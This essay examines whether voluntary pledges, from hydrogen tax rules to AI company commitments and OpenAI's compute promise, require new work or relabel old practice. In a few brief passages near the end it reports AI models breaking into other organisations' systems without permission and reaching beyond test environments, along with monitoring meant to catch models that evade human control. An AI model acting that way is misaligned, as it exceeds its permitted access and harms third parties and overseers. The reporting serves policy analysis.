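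Developers hurried to begin construction in July 2025 to keep their wind and solar credits. Meanwhile, President Trump had ordered the Treasury to define "begin construction", and it chose a narrow definition. A rule that depends on a date needs a precise definition of the event that sets it, because a plant can begin construction years before it first sells electricity. The IRS avoided this problem for the power plants that supply hydrogen producers by using the start of commercial operation, which registries already record.

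### Which mistakes to accept

The table shows how the 36-month condition treats five invented power sources for a hydrogen plant that opens in July 2030.

| Power source | Exists because of the hydrogen plant? | 36-month condition |
|---|---|---|
| Wind farm for this hydrogen plant, opened in 2029 | Yes | Passes |
| Wind farm that state law required anyway, opened in 2029 | No | Passes |
| Wind farm for this hydrogen plant, which then opened two years late, 41 months after the wind farm | Yes | Fails |
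| Wind farm that has supplied a town since 2015 | No | Fails |
| Old reactor that would close without the hydrogen plant's contract | Yes | Fails, unless the nuclear exception applies |

A counterfactual test would get all five right if officials knew what would have happened otherwise. The start-date test gets the second, the third and possibly the fifth wrong.

The second row shows the more serious weakness. The IRS knew about it and decided that new power counts even when a law requires it, because working out what the law requires is "not straightforward". Auditors of American school grants, by contrast, used to presume that a district would have paid for anything the law required. The IRS also defended the 36-month limit by pointing out that developers open a lot of clean power every year, which should give hydrogen producers plenty of choice. But a producer can then comply by signing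 a contract with a wind farm that would have been built anyway. If the customers who would have bought that power use gas instead, emissions rise just as they would if the producer had contracted with an old wind farm.

The length of the window determines which mistakes are more common. Companies asked for more than 36 months because of delays in supplies and permits. A longer window would let the wind farm in the third row qualify, but it would also admit more power plants that had nothing to do with hydrogen.

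The strongest argument for the start-date test is that applicants have little control over the result. An opening date is in a public registry, while a forecast of returns is in the developer's files, where it can change by 7 percent without anyone noticing. Some of the hydrogen rule is harder to check, since most registries could not yet track certificates by the hour when the IRS wrote it. But an hourly record is still a measurement, so it can settle disputes that a forecast cannot.

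It is too early to say whether the rule works. The hourly condition has not taken effect, and the estimates of what would happen without the conditions come from models. Nobody has studied hydrogen projects the way Calel and colleagues studied Indian wind farms. The evidence against case-by-case counterfactual tests is much firmer, because in India the test did worse than chance.

The counterfactual is still a reasonable question, but that record suggests that officials should answer it once for a whole class of cases, using evidence that applicants can't alter. The nuclear exception does this with income from before the credit existed, and it works because the IRS could draw on years of data about reactors and why they closed. A single company's promise about its own research has no comparable class of cases to draw on, so whoever drafts it may have to rely on dates and add a net-increase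 test to catch projects that merely replace others.

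## The 2023 White House AI commitments: promising what was already done

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House about the safety of their AI models. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The promises had no legal force, and they set no cutoff date for what counted as new work and no total that had to rise.

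### The eight promises

The table covers the September 2023 text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. An outsider could check a promise more easily if it named a quantity, a date, a baseline or a proof, meaning evidence the company must produce.

| Promise | Key words | Quantity or date | Baseline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find faults) | "internal and external red-teaming" | None, but it covers every major release | None | Published account of procedures |
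| Sharing information about risks | "establish or join a forum or mechanism" | None | None | None |
| Protecting model weights | "robust insider threat detection program" | None | The company's protection of its other secrets | None |
| Rewarding outsiders who find faults | "existing bug bounty programs" | None | None | None |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | "provenance, watermarking, or both" | None | None | A tool that recognises the company's content |
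| Reporting on models | "capabilities, limitations" | None, but it covers every significant release | None | The report itself |
| Research on harm to society | "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" | None | None | None |
| Using AI on society's great problems | "support research and development" | None | None | None |

None of the eight commitments includes a quantity, so two people attacking a model for an afternoon would count as red-teaming, as would fifty experts working for six months.

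The third promise comes closest to setting a baseline. It concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and a thief would need to run it. Companies must protect weights from insiders to the same standard as their "most valuable intellectual property", so a company that is careless with its other secrets can be careless with its weights. The fifth promise covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed a watermark, and it sets no deadline for developing one.

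Promises about particular models cover only those more powerful than the company's current best. The July version had set the bar at the industry's best models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could have released a slightly weaker model without having to report on it. The current limit works a little like a start-date test, but it applies to the model and not the safety work, so a company can comply by running last year's tests on this year's model.

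In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary on the July version, Ee and O'Brien noticed another gap. The companies promised to red-team their models but did not say how the results would affect the decision to release them.

### What the companies already did

Leading companies had already adopted several of these practices before they made the commitments. In August 2022, Anthropic published a paper on red-teaming its language models, with a collection of almost 39,000 attacks. In March 2023, OpenAI published a report on the risks and limits of GPT-4, which more than 50 outside experts had helped to test. In April, it opened a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report faults. In 2021, Adobe and Microsoft had helped to found an industry group for recording the origin of images and video.

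When OpenAI signed the commitments, it was already red-teaming its models and reporting on them. It also had a bug bounty programme, but this paid for ordinary software faults and not for tricks that make a model give harmful answers, so extending it to those would have been new work. The bug bounty commitment let companies use existing programmes but asked them to cover their AI systems, so it could have produced a real change.

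Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also acted on the second promise by launching the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Setting up such a body usually takes longer than five days, so they had probably planned it before they signed. The talks with the White House may have been one reason they planned it.

The commitments had no baseline, so existing work (b in the earlier arithmetic) counted in full. OpenAI could keep several promises without renaming anything. This evidence covers only a few leading companies and does not show that Apple or Palantir had similar practices.

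### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well all 16 signatories had kept their promises. It broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using their original wording. The seventh promise, for example, became four questions, on whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

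Wang and colleagues accepted as evidence only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company, 480 answers each. They agreed on 363, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team blames much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the promises.

The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. (Those are the figures in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published. The body of the paper has averages of 53 and 23 percent, because one of its tables gives Palantir full marks on weights while the text puts it among the zeros.)

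Companies earned some of the high marks without effort. The average for marking AI-made content was 92 percent, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and so passed automatically. All 16 earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. All 16 also described what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the market, since a company that sells a model wants customers to know its abilities.

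Other scores were generous. The commitments did not say how much action was enough, so the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The researchers rejected some of the companies' claims. Salesforce said it kept the fourth promise through its bug bounty programme, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta said it had shared information about risks by publishing documents on its models. Those documents had already earned Meta points for public reporting, so the researchers did not count them again.

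### Why a high score does not show a change

Suppose two companies each answered 25 of the 30 questions satisfactorily in December 2024. In June 2023, the first would already have answered 25 satisfactorily, and the second only 10. Both score 83 percent, but only the second has done anything new since the promise. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' practices from before July 2023, so their results cannot distinguish between the two.

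The search also did not separate work done before signing from work done after. The researchers used an AI search tool to look for what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", more than six months before the first signatures, so work done before signing could in principle have earned points. For questions about a particular model, they used the company's leading model at the end of 2024, which makes this less likely.

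Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises better fitted what the first companies to sign already did in their ordinary business. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the extra two months are unlikely to explain the gap. Another possible explanation is that large companies publish more.

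A low score is just as hard to interpret. The companies had promised to report on their models but not to publish any other evidence, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. The 11 companies that scored zero on protecting model weights published nothing that convinced the researchers, but some may have had strong protection.

Someone could still apply the 30 questions to documents from before July 2023 to supply the missing baseline, though only for what companies disclosed. This would probably show some real growth, because a few of the points came from events after the promise. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, earned their points for sharing information with the government by signing agreements that gave model access to the AI Safety Institute, which did not exist when they made the promise.

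Wang and colleagues make three recommendations:

- Promises should be precise, stating a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has reached it.
- They should fit the company. Several signatories mostly do not develop models, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them.
- The public should be able to check them. Companies could publish a report six months after signing on what they did for each promise, and on whether they had changed anything because of it.

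Only the last recommendation deals with relabelling, but it relies on a counterfactual, like the test for Indian wind farms. A report on the day of signing that listed what the company already does would be easier to check. The report after six months could then describe what had changed.

### Seoul: a document by a date

In May 2024 sixteen companies, nine of which had signed the White House promises, made new commitments to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each had to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the deadline as 10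 February 2025 in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks the frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A few weeks after the deadline, it still listed four of the original sixteen as having published nothing: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had "summarized its existing AI governance practices", which METR did not accept as a framework, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. The other ten had published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI.

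IBM's summary is a clear case, deliberate or not, of presenting old work under a new heading to meet a promise. METR could spot this because the promise specified what the document had to be about. Anyone could also see online whether a document existed and when it had appeared. Apart from the reports on models, nothing in the White House text was as easy to check.

The promise required nothing new from three of the ten companies. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the summit began. The other seven published theirs between the summit and the list. Some might have done so anyway, but the deadline is a likely reason that so many did it in nine months. This is the best evidence in either set of promises that a pledge changed what companies did.

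It is harder to tell whether the contents were new. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. Even a complete framework could describe tests that a company already ran, and each company can set its own thresholds at levels where its present safeguards are enough.

Signatories in Seoul also repeated nearly all the White House promises, calling them "current best practices", so one red-teaming exercise can count towards both sets. Anthropic has a web page that matches its actions to each of its commitments, and Wang and colleagues hold it up as an example to other companies. The page is useful, but a reader who adds up its entries will count some work more than once.

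### The case for promising existing work

A promise to continue good work can still be worth having. Red-teaming costs money and can delay a release, so a company under pressure may cut it, but it risks embarrassment if it has publicly promised not to. Delaware Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports a review that found leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". The risk of such cuts is therefore real, but the finding also suggests that public promises do little to prevent them.

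The White House text could hardly have prevented such cuts, because it set no baseline. A promise to maintain something needs a baseline even more than a promise to increase it. The 90 percent floor for American school districts is loose, but an auditor can calculate it. A company that halved its red-teaming in 2024 would still have been red-teaming, so no outsider could have shown that it had broken its commitment.

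The other argument is that a common list holds lagging companies to what the best companies already do voluntarily, which could be valuable even if the leaders change nothing. The White House scores offer little support for this, since the later signatories were still at 45 percent after more than a year, although they may have started lower. The seven new frameworks after Seoul are better evidence.

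Voluntary practice can also lead to law. Anthropic argues that company frameworks like its own helped shape rules in California, New York and the European Union that now require developers to publish such frameworks. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 promises, says in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) that the White House knew voluntary pledges "alone would not be enough", which is why President Biden followed them with an executive order. President Trump later revoked that order, and in September 2026 he returned to voluntary promises with his own accord.

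### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the best-known promise in any of these frameworks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had defined levels of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. If the company's models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, the original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

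Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now promises to delay development mainly when it has a clear lead over its rivals or when all its strongest rivals can show that their own models are safe, and Anthropic judges whether either condition applies.

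Anthropic's main argument is that a company that paused alone would let less careful ones take the lead. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve", but it thought this would defeat the purpose. Dropping the promise openly was more honest than keeping its wording while making it require less, which would have been close to relabelling.

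One promise that survived was Anthropic's undertaking to keep the safeguards it had introduced in May 2025, including filters "at least as robust as" its first version. This promise maintains existing work, but unlike the White House text, it has a baseline. Anthropic moved the stronger protection against theft by foreign governments, which it had not yet built, to the list for the whole industry. So the company kept the promises it could meet at no extra cost and withdrew those that would have required expensive new work. This fits the defence of pledging existing practice, but it also shows that such a pledge may demand little.

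Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the pause pledge had been weaker than it looked. Starting with the second version, in October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had also doubted that the company would ever pause. They first reacted negatively to the change, but came to think that admitting a limit was better than keeping a promise nobody would follow. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments.

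The Seoul promises make the criticism harder to dismiss. Anthropic had signed a text under which, in the extreme, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The text also let companies change their approach if they publicly explained why, which Anthropic did. Anthropic has probably followed that procedure, but its new policy is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop or deploy such a model.

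Earlier changes to the policy show the same weakness on a smaller scale. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month limit, and then extended the limit to six months. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that rushed tests were worse and that the dangers in question did not depend on theft by a few employees. Both may be good reasons, but a company that writes, interprets and amends its own promise can always change the promise to match what it does. Outsiders know about these changes only because the policy contained definite terms and Anthropic published its amendments.

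Anthropic's conduct since then leaves the argument unsettled. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No pledge required this. That month, its chief executive called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while arguing that companies should slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A company can evidently be cautious without a promise, but it can also stop being cautious when it likes, and nobody knows whether the old policy would have led to a longer pause.

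Some of what replaced the pledge is much easier to check than anything in the White House text. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of having, by 1 January 2027, an internal red-teaming method that found at least as many serious ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The goal has a deadline, a standard of comparison and a report as proof. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had met the goal early, after comparing the method with bounties it had run between April and September.

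Even so, Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments", and it sets and grades them itself. Williams and Freund suggest that it could bind itself to minimum staffing or funding for them. OpenAI made that kind of promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of its compute to safety research.

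## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* a new team to work on aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. It gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems and promised a fifth of its compute for the work. This looked much firmer than the White House commitments OpenAI signed about two weeks later, which contained no quantities.

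In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team, and people familiar with its work said it had received only a small part of the promised compute. In July OpenAI told five senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company.

### What the announcement promised

OpenAI stated the promise twice, in slightly different words. In the opening summary, it said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" would go to the problem of aligning superintelligence. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute".

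Someone who read only the summary would naturally take "this effort" to mean the new team. In the longer version, OpenAI commits the compute to a problem, whichever team works on it. Both versions concern superintelligence, not safety in general. OpenAI wrote that the team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on other risks, including misuse, disinformation and bias.

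That sentence partly serves as a classification rule, because it places ordinary safety work outside the promise. It also sounds like a baseline, but OpenAI did not say how much compute the existing work used, so no outsider could have shown it if the company later cut that work to make room for the new team.

The Superalignment team also came partly from OpenAI's earlier alignment team. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike, who ran the new team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said the earlier team had had two halves. One had worked on current models such as GPT-4, and other teams had since taken over that work. The other had worked on problems OpenAI did not have yet, and was now basically the Superalignment team. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports a post in which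 Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one.

Any compute those researchers were already using would therefore have counted towards the 20 percent, but it was probably a small part of the total. Leike thought the pledge might exceed all other investment in alignment, so OpenAI could not have kept it in full without a lot of new work.

### What it left open

OpenAI left several terms undefined:

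- **The unit.** It did not say whether it would count chips, hours of chip use or money. An hour on an old chip does much less work than an hour on a new one.
- **The size of the stock.** Leike told Filan that "secured to date" meant everything OpenAI could use at the time plus everything it had ordered. The announcement gave no figure for either.
- **The schedule.** OpenAI could spread the compute evenly over the four years or leave most of it to the end.
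- **Use or availability.** "Dedicating" compute could mean using it or only reserving it. Leike said the team might need much less than its share, or might need more and have to ask.
- **What counts.** The announcement listed research areas but added that they would probably change.
- **Who checks.** OpenAI named no auditor and promised no report on the figure.

Leike's explanation of the number suggests why OpenAI defined it so loosely. OpenAI wanted a share large enough to show that it was serious, but not so large that people would doubt whether it could still train leading models. Nobody had calculated the 20 percent from what the research needed.

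Other people soon restated the promise in ways that changed it. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating a fifth of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which could include chips the company had not yet bought. Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said OpenAI would give the project "over 20% of their computational resources". Both descriptions suggest that the amount of compute would grow with the company. Filan asked Leike whether OpenAI would keep the proportion as it acquired more compute, and Leike said that would depend on how things went.

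### How a fifth can become half a percent

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, Kahn (2024) reports that the team never learned how to calculate its share. One source said the promise could have meant 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

Suppose a company's stock of chips in July 2023 provides 100 units of compute a year, and its capacity triples every year. It uses 100 units in the first year and 2,700 in the fourth. The table shows how much compute would go to alignment under each schedule, and what share of that year's total it would be.

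| Year | Compute in use | 5 units a year | Most in the last year | 20 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 300 | 5 (1.7%) | 1 (0.3%) | 20 (6.7%) |
| 3 | 900 | 5 (0.6%) | 1 (0.1%) | 20 (2.2%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 (0.2%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 (0.7%) |
| Total | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 20 (0.5%) | 80 (2%) |

If the company uses *a* units a year for alignment and its capacity grows by a factor of *g* each year, the share in year *t* is

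share = a / (100 × g^(t−1))

The numerator stays fixed while the denominator grows, so the share shrinks whenever *g* is above 1. The tripling is invented, but slower growth gives a similar result. If capacity doubled each year, 20 units would be 1.3 percent of the four-year total.

Someone who took the promise to mean a fifth of all the compute the company used would expect 800 units, 40 times what the least demanding reading requires. On that reading, the company could do nothing until the last year and then keep its whole promise with less than three days of its compute.

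Promising a share of a fixed stock of compute can be reasonable. OpenAI did not know how much compute it would have in 2027, but it could keep a promise about chips it already owned or had ordered. The words "to date" were accurate, and careful readers could see that the promise did not cover later purchases. But the headline figure was a percentage, and most people would take that to mean a share of all OpenAI's compute, including what it bought later.

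### What the team received

Six anonymous people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to a fifth of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. The team instead got its compute through the company's ordinary quarterly budgets.

Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests, although the team's total compute was far below 20 percent. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

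The team did do new work. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. One source said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the shortages began. Five said they got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. The sixth source said the shortages had existed from the start, in which case OpenAI probably never arranged to keep its promise. If the other five are right, OpenAI may have made the promise in good faith and failed to keep it because of the power struggle.

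Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs in the company.

In an April 2026 New Yorker article, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that the team had received between 1 and 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it. A researcher added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the team had been "a pretty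 effective retention tool".

Most of these people were anonymous and on the team's side, and some may have spoken to both publications. But Leike complained under his own name, and the two accounts, published two years apart, agree that the team received far less than it expected.

By the end of its first year, the invented company's capacity has reached 300 units a year, so an even schedule of 5 units comes to 1.7 percent of that capacity. This is within the range the New Yorker reported. A company that was exactly on schedule could therefore have produced the figure that looks damning, and the figure alone does not settle whether OpenAI broke its promise.

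The refused requests are harder to explain. If OpenAI had meant to spread the compute evenly, or to let the team use it when needed, it should have given chips to a team so far below its share when the team asked. The refusals would fit a plan to deliver most of the compute near the end, but neither account describes one. If Murati did call the commitment unrealistic, OpenAI most likely had no plan to meet it.

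Another weakness in the wording is that it lets OpenAI count time on old hardware. If a new chip does three times as much work in an hour as an old one, 5 hours on an old chip are worth less than 2 on a new one. The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so by 2027 the company could try to keep it with chips it no longer wanted for anything else.

### From superintelligence to safety

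In July 2024 five senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what the real percentage was.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it "had secured" to AI safety over several years. He wrote that the commitment was "always intended" to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team, and that OpenAI was continuing to uphold it. He did not say what percentage OpenAI had used. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) described this as a promise of 20 percent of the company's computing resources, omitting that the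 percentage applied to a fixed amount of compute already secured.

Altman left it out as well. In a post of 1 August, reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024), he wrote that OpenAI had promised "last july" to give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company.

| Statement | Share of what? | For what? | Over what period? |
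|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured by then | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety across the company | Several years |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "the computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

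Taken literally, Altman's sentence commits OpenAI to far more compute than the announcement did, because the 20 percent is no longer limited to what the company had secured by 2023. The commitment is also much easier to meet, because a lot more work counts toward it.

The wording of OpenAI's announcement supported Kwon on one point. It said that the compute was for solving the problem of superintelligence alignment and that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. One critic, who had at first accused the company of denying its own promise, reread the announcement and accepted that OpenAI had pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment, not to the Superalignment team. He still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the commitment by refusing the team compute without telling it when any would come. But he conceded that, taken literally, the text might not require OpenAI to provide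 any compute until 2027.

The correction helps OpenAI only against the charge that it took compute from a particular team. It does not support Kwon's shift from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general. OpenAI itself had distinguished the two when it described the new work as additional to its efforts on ChatGPT, misuse and bias. Three weeks after the announcement, Leike also told Filan that the compute would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence", which allows for work by other teams, but only on that subject.

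The summary at the top of the announcement also counts against Kwon's account, although less strongly. OpenAI introduced the team and the compute in a single sentence, and for a year it let people believe that the compute was for the team. If it had always intended the compute for the whole company, it could have told the team's leaders so when they asked for chips, but none of Kahn's sources mentions such an explanation.

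The invented company at the start widened its definition in the same way to count its testing as safety work. OpenAI only had to describe the promise more broadly than it had a year earlier, and it could then count work that had never been part of the promise. It may not have needed to rename anything in its own accounts.

Developments in 2026 show how much the broader category can include. *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports that OpenAI began using AI systems to monitor its most capable models and expected this to add about 20 percent to the compute used for running them. The article warns that this does not mean a fifth of the company's chips go to alignment. Suppose the invented company uses a tenth of its fourth-year compute, or 270 units, to run models that it monitors. Monitoring would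 use another 54 units, more than twice the 20 units that an even schedule requires over the whole four years.

OpenAI introduced the monitoring because of how its new models behaved, including an attack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and would presumably have done so without any pledge. The monitoring is harder to classify than ordinary safety work on ChatGPT because it is meant to catch models that evade human control, which is close to the problem OpenAI described in 2023.

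### What could still be checked before July 2027

The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have produced better evidence. Musk, one of the company's founders, claimed that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports the testimony of Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another OpenAI safety team and watched the company turn from research towards products. She said it would be difficult to achieve the mission without the work of her team and the Superalignment team. Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial products needed a lot of compute, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

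The article reports no figure from her for the compute the safety teams received. It also says she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team, but Kahn had reported that May that the team had been disbanded. The jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had filed his suit too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore did not settle whether the company had kept its promises about safety.

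Even so, the records that would answer the question should still exist, and four of them matter most:

- **Contracts and purchase orders up to 5 July 2023** would show the size of the stock.
- **The quarterly compute budgets** would show how much went to each team, and the flex requests would show how much OpenAI refused.
- **Project descriptions** would show which work belonged to the promise. The announcement named five areas, including using AI to help people judge other AI systems and searching inside models for signs of dangerous behaviour. An auditor could count work in those areas by any team and report other safety work separately.
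- **Any plan for the remaining months** would show whether OpenAI intends to provide the rest before the deadline.

Publishing the total compute it had secured by July 2023 would do OpenAI little harm, because that figure reveals almost nothing about its position today. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from November 2026, says the company released data on its models' "perplexity", a measure of how well they predict text, "despite its competitive sensitivity". The statement proposes limits on how capable AI becomes and proof of safeguards before companies go beyond set thresholds, but neither principle includes an amount of compute for safety research.

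Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that on 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements giving four independent assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, access to its internal work. Depending on the evaluation, they can see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to researchers. Their first task is to assess the alignment of OpenAI's models and the safeguards around them. OpenAI's description of their access does not mention compute budgets, so they could check the 2023 promise only if the company agreed to share those records too.

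## The 2026 White House accord and the pledges of that autumn

On 29 September 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI signed its agreements with the four assessors, OpenAI's president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord promises four kinds of check on the companies' most advanced models. President Trump also signed it and called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

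### Four layers on one page

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company undertakes to:

1. "implement robust internal controls" that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, especially around cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems;
2. "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults;
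3. "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who checks from outside whether the controls work;
4. choose "an independent committee of the board of directors" to receive everyone's reports and see that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

AI Central, a newsletter critical of the accord, counted 308 words in it and objected that it uses "should" throughout. The objection is only partly fair. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the closing sentence, which includes the words "each of our companies are committed to doing this", so a company that did nothing could not easily claim that it had only expressed an opinion.

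The bigger problem is that the accord, like most of the 2023 White House promises, gives no quantity, date or baseline. "Robust" controls could mean one engineer reading logs or a department of fifty. The National Law Review adds that the accord sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and does not require anyone to publish an audit.

The clause about hacking is the easiest for an outsider to test, because a break-in has a victim who can report it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the clause follows disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported models that reached beyond their test environments. But even this clause promises only controls meant to prevent break-ins, so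 after another incident a company could say that its controls were robust and had failed once.

### Did the companies already do all this?

AI Central's main criticism is that the companies promised nothing new, because every leading AI company already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. It also suggests a motive. The accord says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law, and a company that already has them would then comply at little cost while smaller rivals paid to catch up.

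AI Central gives no dates or documents for the claim that all six companies had every layer. Some of the evidence can be dated, though, and it differs a lot between companies.

| Company | Evidence from before the accord | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety framework since 2023; promise in October 2024 of a roughly yearly outside review of whether it follows the framework | Whether a board committee oversees safety |
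| OpenAI | Safety framework since 2023; independent board committee on safety since September 2024 | Whether outsiders audited its controls |
| Google | Safety framework since May 2024; outside tests of its Gemini 3 Pro model in 2025 | Whether outsiders audited its controls; whether a board committee oversees safety |
| Meta | Safety framework since February 2025; long-standing board committee on audit and risk | Whether outsiders audited its controls; whether the committee covers AI safety |
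| xAI | Draft safety framework since February 2025 | Everything beyond the first layer |
| Nvidia | The 2023 White House promises | Whether it had any of the four layers |

The companies may have had more than they published. Still, the charge of relabelling is strongest for the first layer, because a safety framework describes tests and safeguards that a company says it uses. The charge also holds for OpenAI's board committee, which could already delay a model's release two years before the accord.

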